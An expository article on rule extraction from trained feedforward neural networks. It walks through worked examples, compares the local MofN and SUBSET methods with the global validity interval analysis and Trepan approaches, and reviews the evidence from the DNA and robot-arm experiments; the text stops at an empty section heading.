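# The limits of extracting rules from neural networks one unit at a time

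## How a trained network is turned into rules

Rule extraction is a family of methods for describing a trained neural network with logical if-then rules that a person can read. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting many numerical parameters, and people can rarely tell from those numbers why the network classifies one patient as "heart disease" and the next as "healthy". A rule such as "if the ECG is abnormal and cholesterol is above 200, then heart disease" would explain it. On some problems, neural networks predict better than models that are readable from the start, such as decision trees, and extraction is worth the trouble in those cases.

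*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers on the subject. The first method dates from 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, then the field declined, and it has recently picked up again along with the wider interest in how networks work. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), sorted the early methods into two groups. Local rule extraction writes rules for each unit inside the network and then combines them. Global rule extraction writes rules that link the inputs directly to the network's outputs.

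### Units, weights and activations

The networks are feed-forward, meaning that they have layers of simple processing units and signals run one way, from input to output. Every unit has an activation, usually a number between 0 and 1. The activations of the input units represent the case, with a true-or-false feature coded as 1 or 0. The output units give the answer. The units between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden units, or neurons in recent papers.

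Each connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number. To find the activation of a hidden or output unit, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the unit's net input:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + bias

A transfer function then converts the net input, z, into an activation. A threshold unit has an activation of 1 if z is above zero and 0 otherwise. A logistic unit has an activation of 1/(1+e^(−z)), which follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The logistic activation is about 0.007 at z = −5 and about 0.993 at z = 5, so the two kinds of unit barely differ at those values. They differ more when z is closer to zero. At z = 1, the logistic unit has an activation of 0.73 and the threshold unit has an activation of 1. An activation like 0.73, which is well away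 from both 0 and 1 and whose size carries information, is called a graded activation.

Networks use sigmoids because backpropagation, the usual training method, needs a transfer function with a slope. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error on the training examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A threshold function is flat everywhere except at its single jump, so it has no slope that backpropagation can use.

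A network without hidden units can draw only a linear boundary between its classes, so it cannot represent even the condition "exactly one of A and B is true". Hidden units remove this limit by recoding the inputs into new properties for which a linear boundary is enough. Craven calls these properties, which the network's later layers use, derived features. A derived feature need not match any concept that people already have, and it need not be confined to one unit. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activation over many hidden units, and each of those units takes part in many concepts.

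### What makes a set of rules good

Craven defines the extraction task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a single rule more strictly, as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), which means that whenever an input x meets the condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets the condition ψ. A single counterexample among all possible inputs makes the rule false. Most practical methods use a weaker standard and measure how often the rules are right.

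Extracted rules can be judged by their accuracy or their fidelity. Accuracy is the share of examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 patients correctly. Rules that reproduce all 100 of its answers, including the 20 mistakes, have a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to understand the network, because rules that correct its mistakes describe it less well. Craven measures both on examples that were held back from the extraction method, so that rules cannot score well just by fitting cases the method has already seen.

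Comprehensibility is harder to measure, and researchers mostly measure size instead, though not all in the same way. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) reports the number of rules and their average length. Craven, whose method produces decision trees, counts the tests in a tree and how many times those tests refer to an input feature. He assumes that, other things being equal, people find a shorter description easier to understand.

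### One unit: the five-input example

Craven and his supervisor Jude Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, work through a network small enough to check by hand; the thesis uses it too. It has five true-or-false inputs, one output y, and no hidden units. The output is a threshold unit. Its weights from x1 to x5 are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and its bias is −9, so its net input is

z = 6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 + 0x4 − 4x5 − 9

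Three rules describe this network completely:

- y if x1 and x2 and x3
- y if x1 and x2 and not x5
- y if x1 and x3 and not x5

Each rule is conjunctive, meaning it fires when all its literals hold. A literal is a single condition, such as "x1 is true" or "x5 is false".

The second rule applies when x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. x1 and x2 contribute 6 + 4 = 10, and x5, which has a weight of −4, contributes nothing because it is false. The bias of −9 brings the net input to 1. The rule leaves x3 and x4 open, so it is valid only if the net input stays above zero for every setting of those two. x3 has a weight of 4 and x4 a weight of 0, so together they add between 0 and 4. (Craven's thesis mistakenly prints the upper bound as 6; the 4 in the article fits the weights.) The net input is therefore between 1 and 5 in every case the rule covers, and the output is always 1.

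The rule is also as general as it can be, because removing any literal would make it wrong in some cases. Without "not x5", it would cover the case in which x1, x2 and x5 are true and x3 is false, where the net input is 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3 and the output is 0. Without x2, it would cover the case in which only x1 is true, where the net input is again −3. Without x1, the net input could fall to −5.

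The third rule works by the same arithmetic, since x2 and x3 have equal weights. In the first rule, the three literals bring the net input to 5, and x5 can subtract at most 4.

One can also see why no further rules are needed. If x1 is false, the best the other inputs can do is 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so x1 has to appear in every rule. If x1 is true, let k be the number of literals that hold among "x2", "x3" and "not x5". The net input is then 4k − 7, which is positive exactly when k is 2 or 3. This gives a single rule in place of three:

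- y if x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}

The second half of that condition is an m-of-n expression, which holds when at least m of its n literals hold. It is equivalent to an "and" when m equals n and to an "or" when m equals 1. A rule that uses such an expression is called an m-of-n rule. The three conjunctive rules contain nine literals in total. Craven counts all n literals in an m-of-n expression, so the m-of-n version has four feature references.

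The saving can be very large for units with many inputs. *Extracting Propositional Rules from Feed-forward Neural Networks*, by Bader, Hölldobler and Mayer-Eichberger, considers a threshold unit with n equal weights that switches on when at least half of its inputs are on. A conjunctive description needs a separate rule for every way of choosing half the inputs. For 10 inputs, that is 252 rules, and a single 5-of-10 rule replaces them all. Towell and Shavlik built an extraction method, MofN, around such rules.

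The example has a threshold output unit, but the same rules would work for a logistic unit, given a decision procedure, which is a convention for choosing a class from the activations. If the procedure is to predict y whenever the activation exceeds 0.5, the rules stay the same because a logistic activation exceeds 0.5 exactly when the net input exceeds zero. A network with one output unit per class usually predicts the class whose unit has the highest activation. A rule then describes conditions under which that unit has a higher activation than the others.

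### Many units: local and global extraction

Most networks of interest have hidden units. The local approach handles these networks by splitting them into single-layer pieces, each consisting of one hidden or output unit and the units that feed it. It applies the one-unit procedure to each piece, then combines the resulting rules.

Craven and Shavlik illustrate this with a network of five inputs, three hidden units (h1, h2 and h3) and one output. The rules for the hidden units are:

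- h1 if x1 and x2
- h2 if x2 and x3 and x4
- h3 if x5

and the rule for the output is

- y if h1 or h2 or h3

The example comes without weights, but suitable ones are easy to find. If h1 has weights of 2 from x1 and x2 and a bias of −3, its net input is 1 when both are true and at most −1 otherwise. If the output unit has weights of 2 from all three hidden units and a bias of −1, any one of them can turn it on. Replacing each hidden unit in the output rule with its own condition gives three rules that use only the inputs: y if x1 and x2; y if x2 and x3 and x4; y if x5. A reader can use this final list or keep the rules for h1, h2 and h3 as intermediate steps in the explanation.

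Working one unit at a time also shortens the search for rules. With n true-or-false inputs, there are 3ⁿ possible conjunctive conditions (243 for five inputs), because each input can be required to be true, required to be false, or left out. In a single unit, though, the sign of a weight determines whether a true input raises or lowers the unit's activation. A rule for turning the unit on therefore never needs to require a positively weighted input to be false or a negatively weighted input to be true. That leaves two options per input, so the count drops to 2ⁿ, or 32. This shortcut can fail across a whole network, because an input may raise the output in one context and lower it in another.

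Bader and colleagues extract rules from one small network both ways. The network has two inputs, A and B, four hidden units and two outputs, G and H, all of them threshold units with activations of −1 and +1. The crude global method presents all four combinations of A and B to the network and, for each combination, writes a rule for every output that is on. This gives six rules, two for G and four for H. The method doesn't require examining the weights, but the number of combinations doubles with every added input.

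The local method first finds a rule for each unit. G is on when hidden units E and F are on, or when C, D and F are. C is on when A or B is, D when B is on but A is not, E when A is on but B is not, and F always. Substituting these rules into the rule for G and simplifying shows that G is on when exactly one of A and B is, a condition that no network without hidden units can represent. H is always on. Both methods must give the same result here because, as Bader and colleagues prove, the combined rules for threshold units always describe the output correctly.

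Later authors mostly call local methods decompositional and methods that treat the network as a black box pedagogical. The terms go back to Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, and papers such as *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) and *Bern2Edge* (2026) still use them. As El Mekkaoui and colleagues note, current work on explaining AI systems uses "local" in a second sense, for an explanation of the decision on one particular example. Here the word keeps Craven's sense.

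Some of the methods that Craven counts as global use the network's internals, so "global" and "pedagogical" are not quite equivalent, although El Mekkaoui and colleagues treat them as the same. The clearest example is validity interval analysis, Thrun's method in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*. To test a candidate rule, it fixes the inputs in the rule, lets the others take any permitted value, and calculates the range of activations possible for each unit, working both forward and backward through the layers. It accepts the rule only if those ranges guarantee the predicted class. This calculation uses every weight in the network, but Craven calls the method global because the finished rule contains only inputs and outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list it among the pedagogical methods, while Corbett-Clark (1998), in *Explanation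 from Neural Networks*, gives it a separate class, "functional". Craven's division is more useful for judging local extraction because it depends on whether the description contains rules about hidden units.

Local rule extraction assumes that each hidden and output unit behaves like a threshold unit, so a rule only needs to record whether the unit is on or off. It also assumes that each hidden unit stands for a meaningful concept, so a person can understand a rule about that unit alone. Craven also worries that, with rules for every hidden unit, the rule set may grow with the network even when a larger network has learned nothing more complex.

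## The case for reading each hidden unit as a rule

Several research groups built local extraction methods in the early 1990s. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, Fu (1991) presented KT, which finds rules for and against a conclusion, and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Craven also counts Gallant, and Sethi and Yoo, among the developers of such methods. Towell and Shavlik (1993) made the fullest case for the approach in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. They stated what their method assumes about a trained network, gave their reasons for believing it, and compared the extracted rules with the networks on real data.

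### Two assumptions and the grounds for them

Two years earlier, Towell and Shavlik had written in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that almost every extraction method makes two assumptions. The on-off assumption is that every unit in a trained network has an activation near 1 or near 0. The stable-meaning assumption is that training does not significantly shift what a unit means, so if a unit stood for a concept before training, the rule extracted from it afterwards can carry that concept's name.

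Towell and Shavlik's stable-meaning assumption is that a hidden unit keeps a meaning it already had. This is narrower than the assumption Craven criticises, that every hidden unit stands for a meaningful concept. It makes sense only if the hidden units start with meanings, which they do in Towell and Shavlik's networks, for reasons explained below.

Part of the evidence was observation. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik wrote, "Examination of trained KNNs validates both of these assumptions." KNNs are knowledge-based neural networks, the kind they worked with. They gave no figures for how close the activations came to 0 or 1. By 1993 they were more careful about the units' meanings, describing them as usually quite stable and citing a 1986 paper by Sutton that suggests this may not hold in general.

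Another argument for the on-off assumption is that a user can impose it on a network, whatever training happens to produce. Multiplying the net input by a constant greater than 1 makes the logistic function steeper, and a steep enough logistic curve is close to a step. Shavlik (1992), in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, considers the on-off condition easy to achieve by steepening the curve in the last stages of training.

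Shavlik offers no such remedy for changes in what hidden units mean. If a distributed representation forms during training, the label on a hidden unit stops matching what the unit does. He left open whether to prevent such representations or somehow take advantage of them.

### What the assumptions buy

If every unit is on or off, each connection carries either its full weight or nothing. Finding a rule for a unit then only requires finding a set of connections whose weights guarantee a net input above zero, whatever the remaining connections carry.

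Fixing each literal by the sign of its weight cuts the number of candidate rules for a unit with n inputs from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. With 20 inputs, the number falls from about 3.5 billion to about 1 million. This saving would also hold for graded activations, since it only requires activations to be between 0 and 1.

Fu and Gallant also limited the length of the rules. With 20 inputs and at most four literals per rule, there are 87,441 candidate rules if each input can appear either plain or negated, and 6,196 if each input's sign is fixed.

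The sizes of the weights also narrow the search. In the five-input example, x1 has the largest weight, 6, and cannot overcome the bias of −9 alone, so no other single input can, and the search can skip them all. Sethi and Yoo showed that, with this shortcut, the number of candidates to examine for a unit with n inputs grows in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n, which is still exponential. For a unit with 100 inputs, the shortcut reduces a search through 2¹⁰⁰ candidates by a factor of about 12.

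When each unit is searched separately, the total number of candidates is the sum of the numbers for each unit. For a network with 20 inputs, five hidden units and one output, the local method needs five searches of 2²⁰ candidates and one of 2⁵, or about 5.2 million candidates. A global search cannot use the signs of individual weights to rule out candidates, so it must cover all 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

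### SUBSET: listing the combinations

The direct way to use these facts is to try sets of connections one after another. Towell and Shavlik call such methods subset algorithms, and wrote their own version, SUBSET, to compare with the method they preferred. They admit to using it as a "straw man", though subset algorithms were the state of the art at the time.

For each hidden and output unit, SUBSET searches for sets of positively weighted connections that together overcome the bias. For each such set, it then searches for the smallest sets of negatively weighted connections that could cancel the surplus. The resulting rule requires everything in the positive set to be true and rules out each of the cancelling combinations.

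In the five-input example, x1 and x2 leave a surplus of 1, which x5 can cancel, so their rule must include "not x5". Adding x3 raises the surplus to 5, which is too large for x5 to cancel, so the rule for all three inputs needs no exception.

The number of sets doubles with every added connection, so every practical version limits the search. Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 method searches in a similar way, allowed at most four conditions in a rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik limited the number of sets instead. On one of their problems, even the lowest safe limit on rule length could have required considering more than 100,000 sets. With either limit, the rules only approximate the network.

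SUBSET's output also tends to hide simple patterns. In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit A has equal positive weights from B, C and D, and a negative weight of the same size from E. SUBSET describes the unit with four conjunctive rules, all special cases of one rule: A if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E}. They kept finding such patterns in SUBSET's rule sets, which led them to a method that looks for m-of-n rules from the start.

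### MofN: counting within groups

MofN treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable, so only the number of connections that are on in each group matters. Towell and Shavlik illustrate the method with a unit Z that has seven inputs, A to G, three with weights close to 6.1 and four with weights close to 1.1. In their notation, they subtract the bias instead of adding it, so the total incoming signal must exceed Z's bias of 10.9.

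1. **Cluster the weights.** The method merges the closest clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves {A, C, F}, with weights from 6.0 to 6.2, and {B, D, E, G}, with weights from 1.0 to 1.2.
2. **Average them.** Every connection in a cluster takes the cluster's average weight, here 6.1 or 1.1.
3. **Eliminate clusters that make no difference.** Shavlik spells out the arithmetic. If at most one of A, C and F is on, the signals add up to at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5. If two or three are on, they add up to at least 12.2. The bias lies between these values, so B, D, E and G can never decide the matter and the method drops them.
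4. **Retrain the biases.** The earlier steps may have changed when a unit switches on. Backpropagation now adjusts the biases while the weights stay fixed, using a steeper logistic function.
5. **Write one rule per unit.** Z is on if 6.1 × (the number of A, C and F that are true) exceeds 10.9.
6. **Simplify.** One true input gives 6.1 and two give 12.2, so the rule becomes "Z if 2 of {A, C, F}".

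In the elimination step, the method usually also has to run the training examples through the network, switching off one cluster at a time. It drops any cluster whose absence never changes whether the unit activates.

Simplification can also turn one rule into several. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that is on when 5.1 × (the number true among B, C, D and E) + 3.5 × (the number true among X, Y and Z) exceeds 10. Three rules replace this formula: the unit is on if at least 2 of {B, C, D, E} are true, if at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z} are true, or if X, Y and Z are all true. If the translation would need more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted formula.

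Towell and Shavlik estimate that MofN's running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of connections per unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially. Towell (1991) says in *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks* that MofN also leaves a reader fewer hidden units, connections and distinct weights to understand.

But MofN changes the network before describing it. The rules written in step 5 match the altered network exactly, but they match the original only as well as the averaging, elimination and retraining allow. Averaging changes little when the weights form tight clusters, but it can change a great deal when they are spread evenly over a range, because the clusters are then arbitrary.

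### Networks that start out as rules

The networks in these studies had clustered weights because Towell and Shavlik built them that way. Their system KBANN, short for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, begins with a set of rules about the problem, usually from textbooks or research papers. These rules may be incomplete or partly wrong. KBANN turns them into a network and trains it on examples. A method such as MofN then extracts a corrected version of the original rules from the trained network.

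Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe how to translate rules into a network. The facts in the rules become input units, the intermediate conclusions become hidden units, and the final conclusions become output units. A condition that must be true gets a weight of 4, and one that must be false gets a weight of −4. For a conjunctive rule with P conditions that must be true, the bias is (P − ½) × 4, which is again a level that the unit's weighted input must exceed.

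For the rule "A if B and C and D and not E", the bias is 2½ × 4 = 10. When the whole rule holds, B, C and D contribute 12, so the net input is 12 − 10 = 2. If any condition fails, the net input is −2 or lower. The net input is therefore always on the correct side of zero. A logistic unit has an activation of 0.88 at 2 and 0.12 at −2, so even in a network made from rules, activations start some way from 0 and 1.

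When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit, and any one of these can turn on the unit for the conclusion. The units must be separate to stop the rules from mixing. If one rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3, and another requires 4, 5, 6 and 7, a single unit connected to all seven would also respond to unwanted combinations such as 1, 3, 4 and 7.

KBANN then adds connections with a weight of zero between neighbouring layers, so that training can bring in facts missing from the rules. It shifts all the weights by tiny random amounts, then trains the network with backpropagation.

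A network built this way suits both assumptions. Its hidden units have names from the start, and its weights begin in three tight groups, at 4, −4 and roughly 0. Craven accepts that the weights stay fairly well clustered after training. But Mooney and Shavlik (2021) write in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* that backpropagation turns the simple logic of the rules into less intuitive weighted sums, which is why extraction is needed at all. Towell and Shavlik also describe an optional penalty that discourages weights from leaving their initial values, mainly to keep the network interpretable, but they did not use it in their 1994 experiments.

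### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested the extraction methods on two problems in molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds and starts reading a gene. Each example was a sequence of 57 nucleotides, with four possible nucleotides at each position, so the network had 228 input units. There were 53 promoters and 53 other sequences. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, required a promoter to have a contact region and a suitable conformation (the twist of the DNA). Contact in turn required two binding sites, called minus-35 and minus-10. These rules were so strict that none of the 53 promoters satisfied them.

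The other problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. Towell and Shavlik drew 1,000 examples, each 60 nucleotides long, at random from a set of 3,190. The starting rules classified 61% of the examples correctly.

They used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the examples into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and rotates until each part has been the test set. They repeated this ten times. They compared SUBSET and MofN with three methods that produce rules without a neural network. C4.5 learns decision trees from the examples alone, while EITHER and LINUS also use the starting rules.

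On the promoter problem, MofN's rules were significantly more accurate on the test examples than those of every other rule-producing method, and statistically indistinguishable from the networks. On splice junctions, MofN, LINUS, the networks and the decision-tree method C4.5 were statistically indistinguishable, and SUBSET was much worse. EITHER could not handle the negations in the splice-junction rules.

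The rule sets differed greatly in size. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 antecedents (Towell and Shavlik's word for literals) on promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 antecedents on splice junctions. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the starting sets and about as many antecedents. This comparison slightly favors MofN because Towell and Shavlik counted its rules before the simplification step, which can split one rule into several.

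They also measured fidelity, and broke it down by whether the network was right:

| Problem and method | Overall agreement with the network | Agreement when the network is right | Agreement when the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

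MofN does better than SUBSET overall on both problems, but the margin should be treated with some caution. All these figures come from training examples. MofN uses the same examples to decide which clusters to drop and where to set the biases, while SUBSET works from the weights alone. The MofN figures for promoters are also hard to reconcile, since no weighted average of 98% and 10% comes to 99%. Rounding or averaging over the trials may explain the discrepancy.

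The last column is the most awkward for anyone who wants to understand the network. The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with a mistaken network must be right. MofN's rules were therefore right in about nine out of ten cases where the network was wrong. Towell and Shavlik think this happens because extraction removes overfitting, meaning accidental patterns in the training examples that the network has picked up through many small weights. As evidence, they note that the rules lose less accuracy than the networks do between training and test examples. In earlier promoter tests the rules had beaten the networks, but that advantage disappeared when Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting. This effect is welcome if the goal is a good classifier, but someone who wants to know why the network misread a particular sequence will learn very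 little from the rules.

### Reading the extracted rules

The promoter rules show why named hidden units are attractive. MofN's top-level rule is "Promoter if Minus10 and Minus35". The conformation rules are gone because the network had learned to disregard them. EITHER, which doesn't use a network, dropped them too, and Towell and Shavlik took the agreement as evidence that conformation matters less than the biological hypothesis suggested. Because one of the units was named "conformation", a reader can see at once that the network disregarded it.

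The rules lower down are harder to read. One rule for Minus10 is clear enough: it requires at least two of three particular nucleotides and forbids three other matches. But five of the eight rules for Minus10 and Minus35 are still weighted sums with a threshold, such as 3.8 times one count plus 3.0 times another, minus 3.0 times a third. Such a formula is a simplified description of the unit's own arithmetic. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", though vastly more comprehensible than the network's 3,000 connections, and note that biologists use a similar notation.

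Nobody knows the correct rules for promoters, so Towell and Shavlik also used the MONKS problems, artificial problems whose correct rules are known. Each has 432 possible cases described by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. They gave KBANN damaged versions of the correct rules, trained the networks, and checked whether extraction recovered the originals. On the first problem, MofN recovered them for four of the five kinds of damage and added some useless conditions for the fifth. The second problem is to decide whether exactly two of six conditions hold, which takes 15 conjunctive rules of six literals each, or a single rule that combines two m-of-n conditions. The networks learned it from only eight of the 15 damaged versions, but whenever MofN's rules classified every case correctly, they were the right rules. These results are good evidence that MofN can recover a clean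 rule from a network that has learned one.

Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, made the splice-junction network more like an ordinary one by adding unnamed hidden units with near-zero random weights. The on-off assumption almost always held for the units that came from rules. It held less reliably for the added units, and the researchers occasionally had to steepen those units' logistic functions during training. They had no concepts to name the added units after, so they named each one after the region of DNA it covered.

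The rules from these units were short, with at most six literals, and fairly consistent. In a typical set, 14 of the 20 literals appeared in at least six of the other nine cross-validation runs. So a unit can yield a readable rule without starting from one. Towell and colleagues had made this easier, however, by connecting each added unit to only 20 neighbouring nucleotides and only one output, and the rest of the network still came from textbook rules.

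### Where its defenders draw the line

Towell and Shavlik list several limits of their method, MofN. It requires a network that was comprehensible before training. If the starting rules lack a concept that the problem needs, training may alter an existing unit to represent it, which makes the unit's name misleading. Adding spare hidden units gives the network room for the missing concept, but those units have no names and are again difficult to interpret.

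Most neural networks start from random weights rather than rules, so they consist entirely of such units. Towell and Shavlik hoped that new training methods would extend MofN to these networks, a possibility that Craven and Shavlik later tested. In their 1991 paper, Towell and Shavlik had already conceded that MofN was limited to knowledge-based networks because "randomly-configured networks violate its assumptions".

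## The objection, and the case for describing the network as a whole

Craven criticised local extraction after building a local method himself. He and Shavlik had extended MofN to ordinary networks by training them so that their weights form clusters. Craven's thesis calls this version MofN-sws, and the chapter on it ends with a list of limitations, most of which apply to every local method. Thrun had published similar doubts shortly before. Both responded by describing the network as a whole, without rules for hidden units.

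### Craven's claims and their hedges

Craven objects to the on-off assumption because hidden units in trained networks "often make use of graded activation values". Output units can break the assumption too, especially in a network with several classes, where the prediction is the class with the most active output unit. That unit may have an activation of only 0.4, as long as the others are lower.

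An earlier example, with three hidden units and the rules "y if x1 and x2", "y if x2 and x3 and x4" and "y if x5", shows the kind of error that can follow. Here h1 and the output keep the weights given there, h2 has weights of 2 from its three inputs and a bias of −5, and h3 has a weight of 2 from x5 and a bias of −1. With threshold units, the rules are exactly right. If all the units are logistic instead and only x1 is true, the three hidden units have negative net inputs, so they count as off in the rules, but their activations are 0.27, 0.01 and 0.27. Together these bring the output's net input to about 0.09, which is above zero, so the network predicts y even though none of the three rules applies.

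In his survey of earlier methods, Craven writes that some local methods assume hidden units are individually meaningful, and that this is often not so. In the MofN-sws chapter, he makes the stronger claim that all local methods implicitly assume this, because they produce rules for each unit. That claim is debatable, since a rule for a meaningless unit can still be correct, even if it doesn't help the reader much. Craven doubts the assumption mainly because networks often learn distributed representations. He also cites work by Andreas Weigend on networks that use many hidden units to represent a smaller number of derived features. In such a network, a rule for one unit may describe only part of a feature.

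Craven writes that local rule sets tend to grow with the network, even though what larger networks have learned "may not be any more complex". He offers this as a general observation, without measurements. This growth matters because very large networks sometimes predict best, and people have the most reason to want those networks explained.

The three problems are independent. If hidden units use graded activations, the rules may misdescribe the network. If hidden units have no individual meaning, the rules may be correct and still explain very little. Even if the rules are correct and the units are meaningful, there may be too many rules to read.

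Thrun bases his objection on distributed representations. He considers the reply that people who want rules should build networks suited to rule extraction. He answers that this would exclude most existing networks, because their designers hardly considered rule extraction, and that it would discourage distributed representations, which researchers often credit with helping networks to generalise.

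### Proving rules with intervals

Thrun's validity interval analysis proves rules by contradiction. To test the rule "if the input lies in this region, the class is C", it assumes that some input in the region gets a different class. It then works out what this would require of every unit in the network. If the requirements conflict, no such input exists and the rule is true.

The analysis gives each unit an interval, meaning a lowest and a highest possible activation. If nothing is known about a unit, its interval starts as 0 to 1. A forward pass uses the intervals in one layer to narrow those in the next. A backward pass narrows the intervals in the earlier layer by ruling out activations that could not have produced activations within the later layer's intervals.

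The logistic function is curved, but it always rises, so each interval of activations corresponds to a single interval of net inputs. Since net inputs are weighted sums, all the constraints between two neighbouring layers are linear. Linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, can then tighten the bounds one at a time. The passes are repeated, and each one can only shrink the intervals or leave them unchanged.

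A network with one input x, two logistic hidden units and a logistic output shows why the backward pass matters. Hidden unit a has a weight of 10 from x and a bias of −5, so it is on when x is true. Hidden unit b has a weight of −10 from x and a bias of 5, so it is on when x is false. The output unit has a weight of 2 from each hidden unit and a bias of −1. The activations of a and b always add to 1, so the output's net input is always 1 and the rule "always y" is correct.

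The forward pass alone cannot prove this. Taken separately, a and b can each have an activation as low as 0.007, and if both did at once, the output would be off. The backward pass starts by assuming that the output is off, which requires a and b to add up to at most 0.5. Each must then be below 0.5, so each must have a negative net input. But b's net input is always the negative of a's, so they cannot both be negative, and the assumption is false.

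Gallant had earlier developed a method that used only the forward pass. Craven notes that Thrun's method confirms valid rules that Gallant's cannot. Thrun's method still misses some valid rules because it analyses each layer of weights separately, which can make the intervals wider than they should be. It never accepts a false rule, but it may reject a true general rule and accept only narrower ones.

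No fast method can avoid every failure of this kind. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for networks of threshold units and for networks of ReLUs, units whose activation equals the net input, or zero if the net input is negative. The proof for ReLUs turns a logical formula into a network for which a certain rule holds only if nothing satisfies the formula. Unless P equals NP, no method can decide whether a rule holds in every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A prover that is always fast and never accepts a false rule must therefore leave some true rules unproved.

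### Ten thousand rules for a robot arm

Thrun tested his method on a robot arm with five joints. He trained a network with five hidden units on 8,192 examples to predict the position of the arm's tip from the joint angles. Some combinations of angles would drive the tip into the table, and he wanted rules that separate these from the safe ones.

Each rule began as a single configuration. The method then widened the permitted range of the angles in small steps, using interval analysis to check that the rule still held. One resulting rule classifies a configuration as safe if the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. It started with ten bounds, an upper and a lower one for each joint, and ended with only these two. It covers 17.1% of all configurations.

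Rules as general as this were common far from the boundary between safe and unsafe, but rules near the boundary were much narrower. Thrun writes that 11 rules covered more than half of the input space on average. His table gives lower figures: 30.2% after 10 rules, 47.8% after 100, 61.6% after 1,000 and 84.4% after 10,000. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, coverage grows quickly at first and then very slowly. Because the boundary is curved and each rule covers a box with straight sides, no finite number of rules can cover the space completely.

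This result complicates Craven's worry about size. Even an incomplete description of a network with only five hidden units took 10,000 rules, none of which referred to a hidden unit. Describing the network as a whole therefore does not guarantee a small rule set. The size also depends heavily on whether the rule language suits what the network has learned. The same method recovered compact rules on the MONKS problems, whose correct rules are short.

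Thrun himself doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that are both accurate and compact. He wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and that symbolic rules might be the wrong language for complex networks.

### Trepan: learning a tree from the network's answers

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik treated extraction as a learning problem instead of seeking proof. Their method, Trepan, runs cases through the network, records the class the network predicts for each, and learns a decision tree from the results. The tree classifies a case through a series of tests, each of which sends the case down one of two branches, until the case reaches a leaf labeled with a class.

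Ordinary tree-learning methods such as C4.5 have a fixed set of examples, and each test divides it further. With 303 patients, five successive even splits would leave fewer than ten per branch, so the lowest tests rest on very little evidence. Trepan can generate new cases and use the network to label them. In most of the thesis experiments, it used at least 10,000 cases to choose each test or class label.

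The new cases have to be realistic, or the tree will describe the network's behaviour on inputs that never occur. Trepan therefore estimates how often each value of each feature occurs in the training data, and draws new values in the same proportions. If a branch is only for patients with abnormal ECGs, Trepan generates only such patients.

It also chooses carefully where to extend the tree. For each node that it could expand, it calculates

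reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of cases reach one node, where fidelity is 90%, and 10% reach another, where fidelity is 50%. The scores are 0.04 and 0.05, so Trepan expands the smaller but less faithful node first.

The tests can be m-of-n expressions. To build one, Trepan starts with the single condition that best separates the classes, then tries adding conditions, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one. For example, "2 of {x1, x2}" might become "2 of {x1, x2, x3}" or "3 of {x1, x2, x3}". In the thesis version, a statistical test blocks additions that don't significantly change how the expression divides the cases.

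A node becomes a leaf when nearly all the cases that reach it belong to one class. Craven and Shavlik's original settings require 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases belong to that class, which takes 52 cases without an exception. The user can also cap the number of tests in the tree, and the cap was 15 in the original paper and 31 in the thesis. Trepan adds one test at a time, producing a series of growing trees, and the thesis version returns the one with the highest fidelity on data held back for this purpose.

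Trepan never examines the weights or hidden units, so graded activations and distributed representations are not a problem. It works equally well on models that are not neural networks. A tree also covers every possible input, while a set of separately proved rules can leave gaps.

### How closely the trees follow the networks

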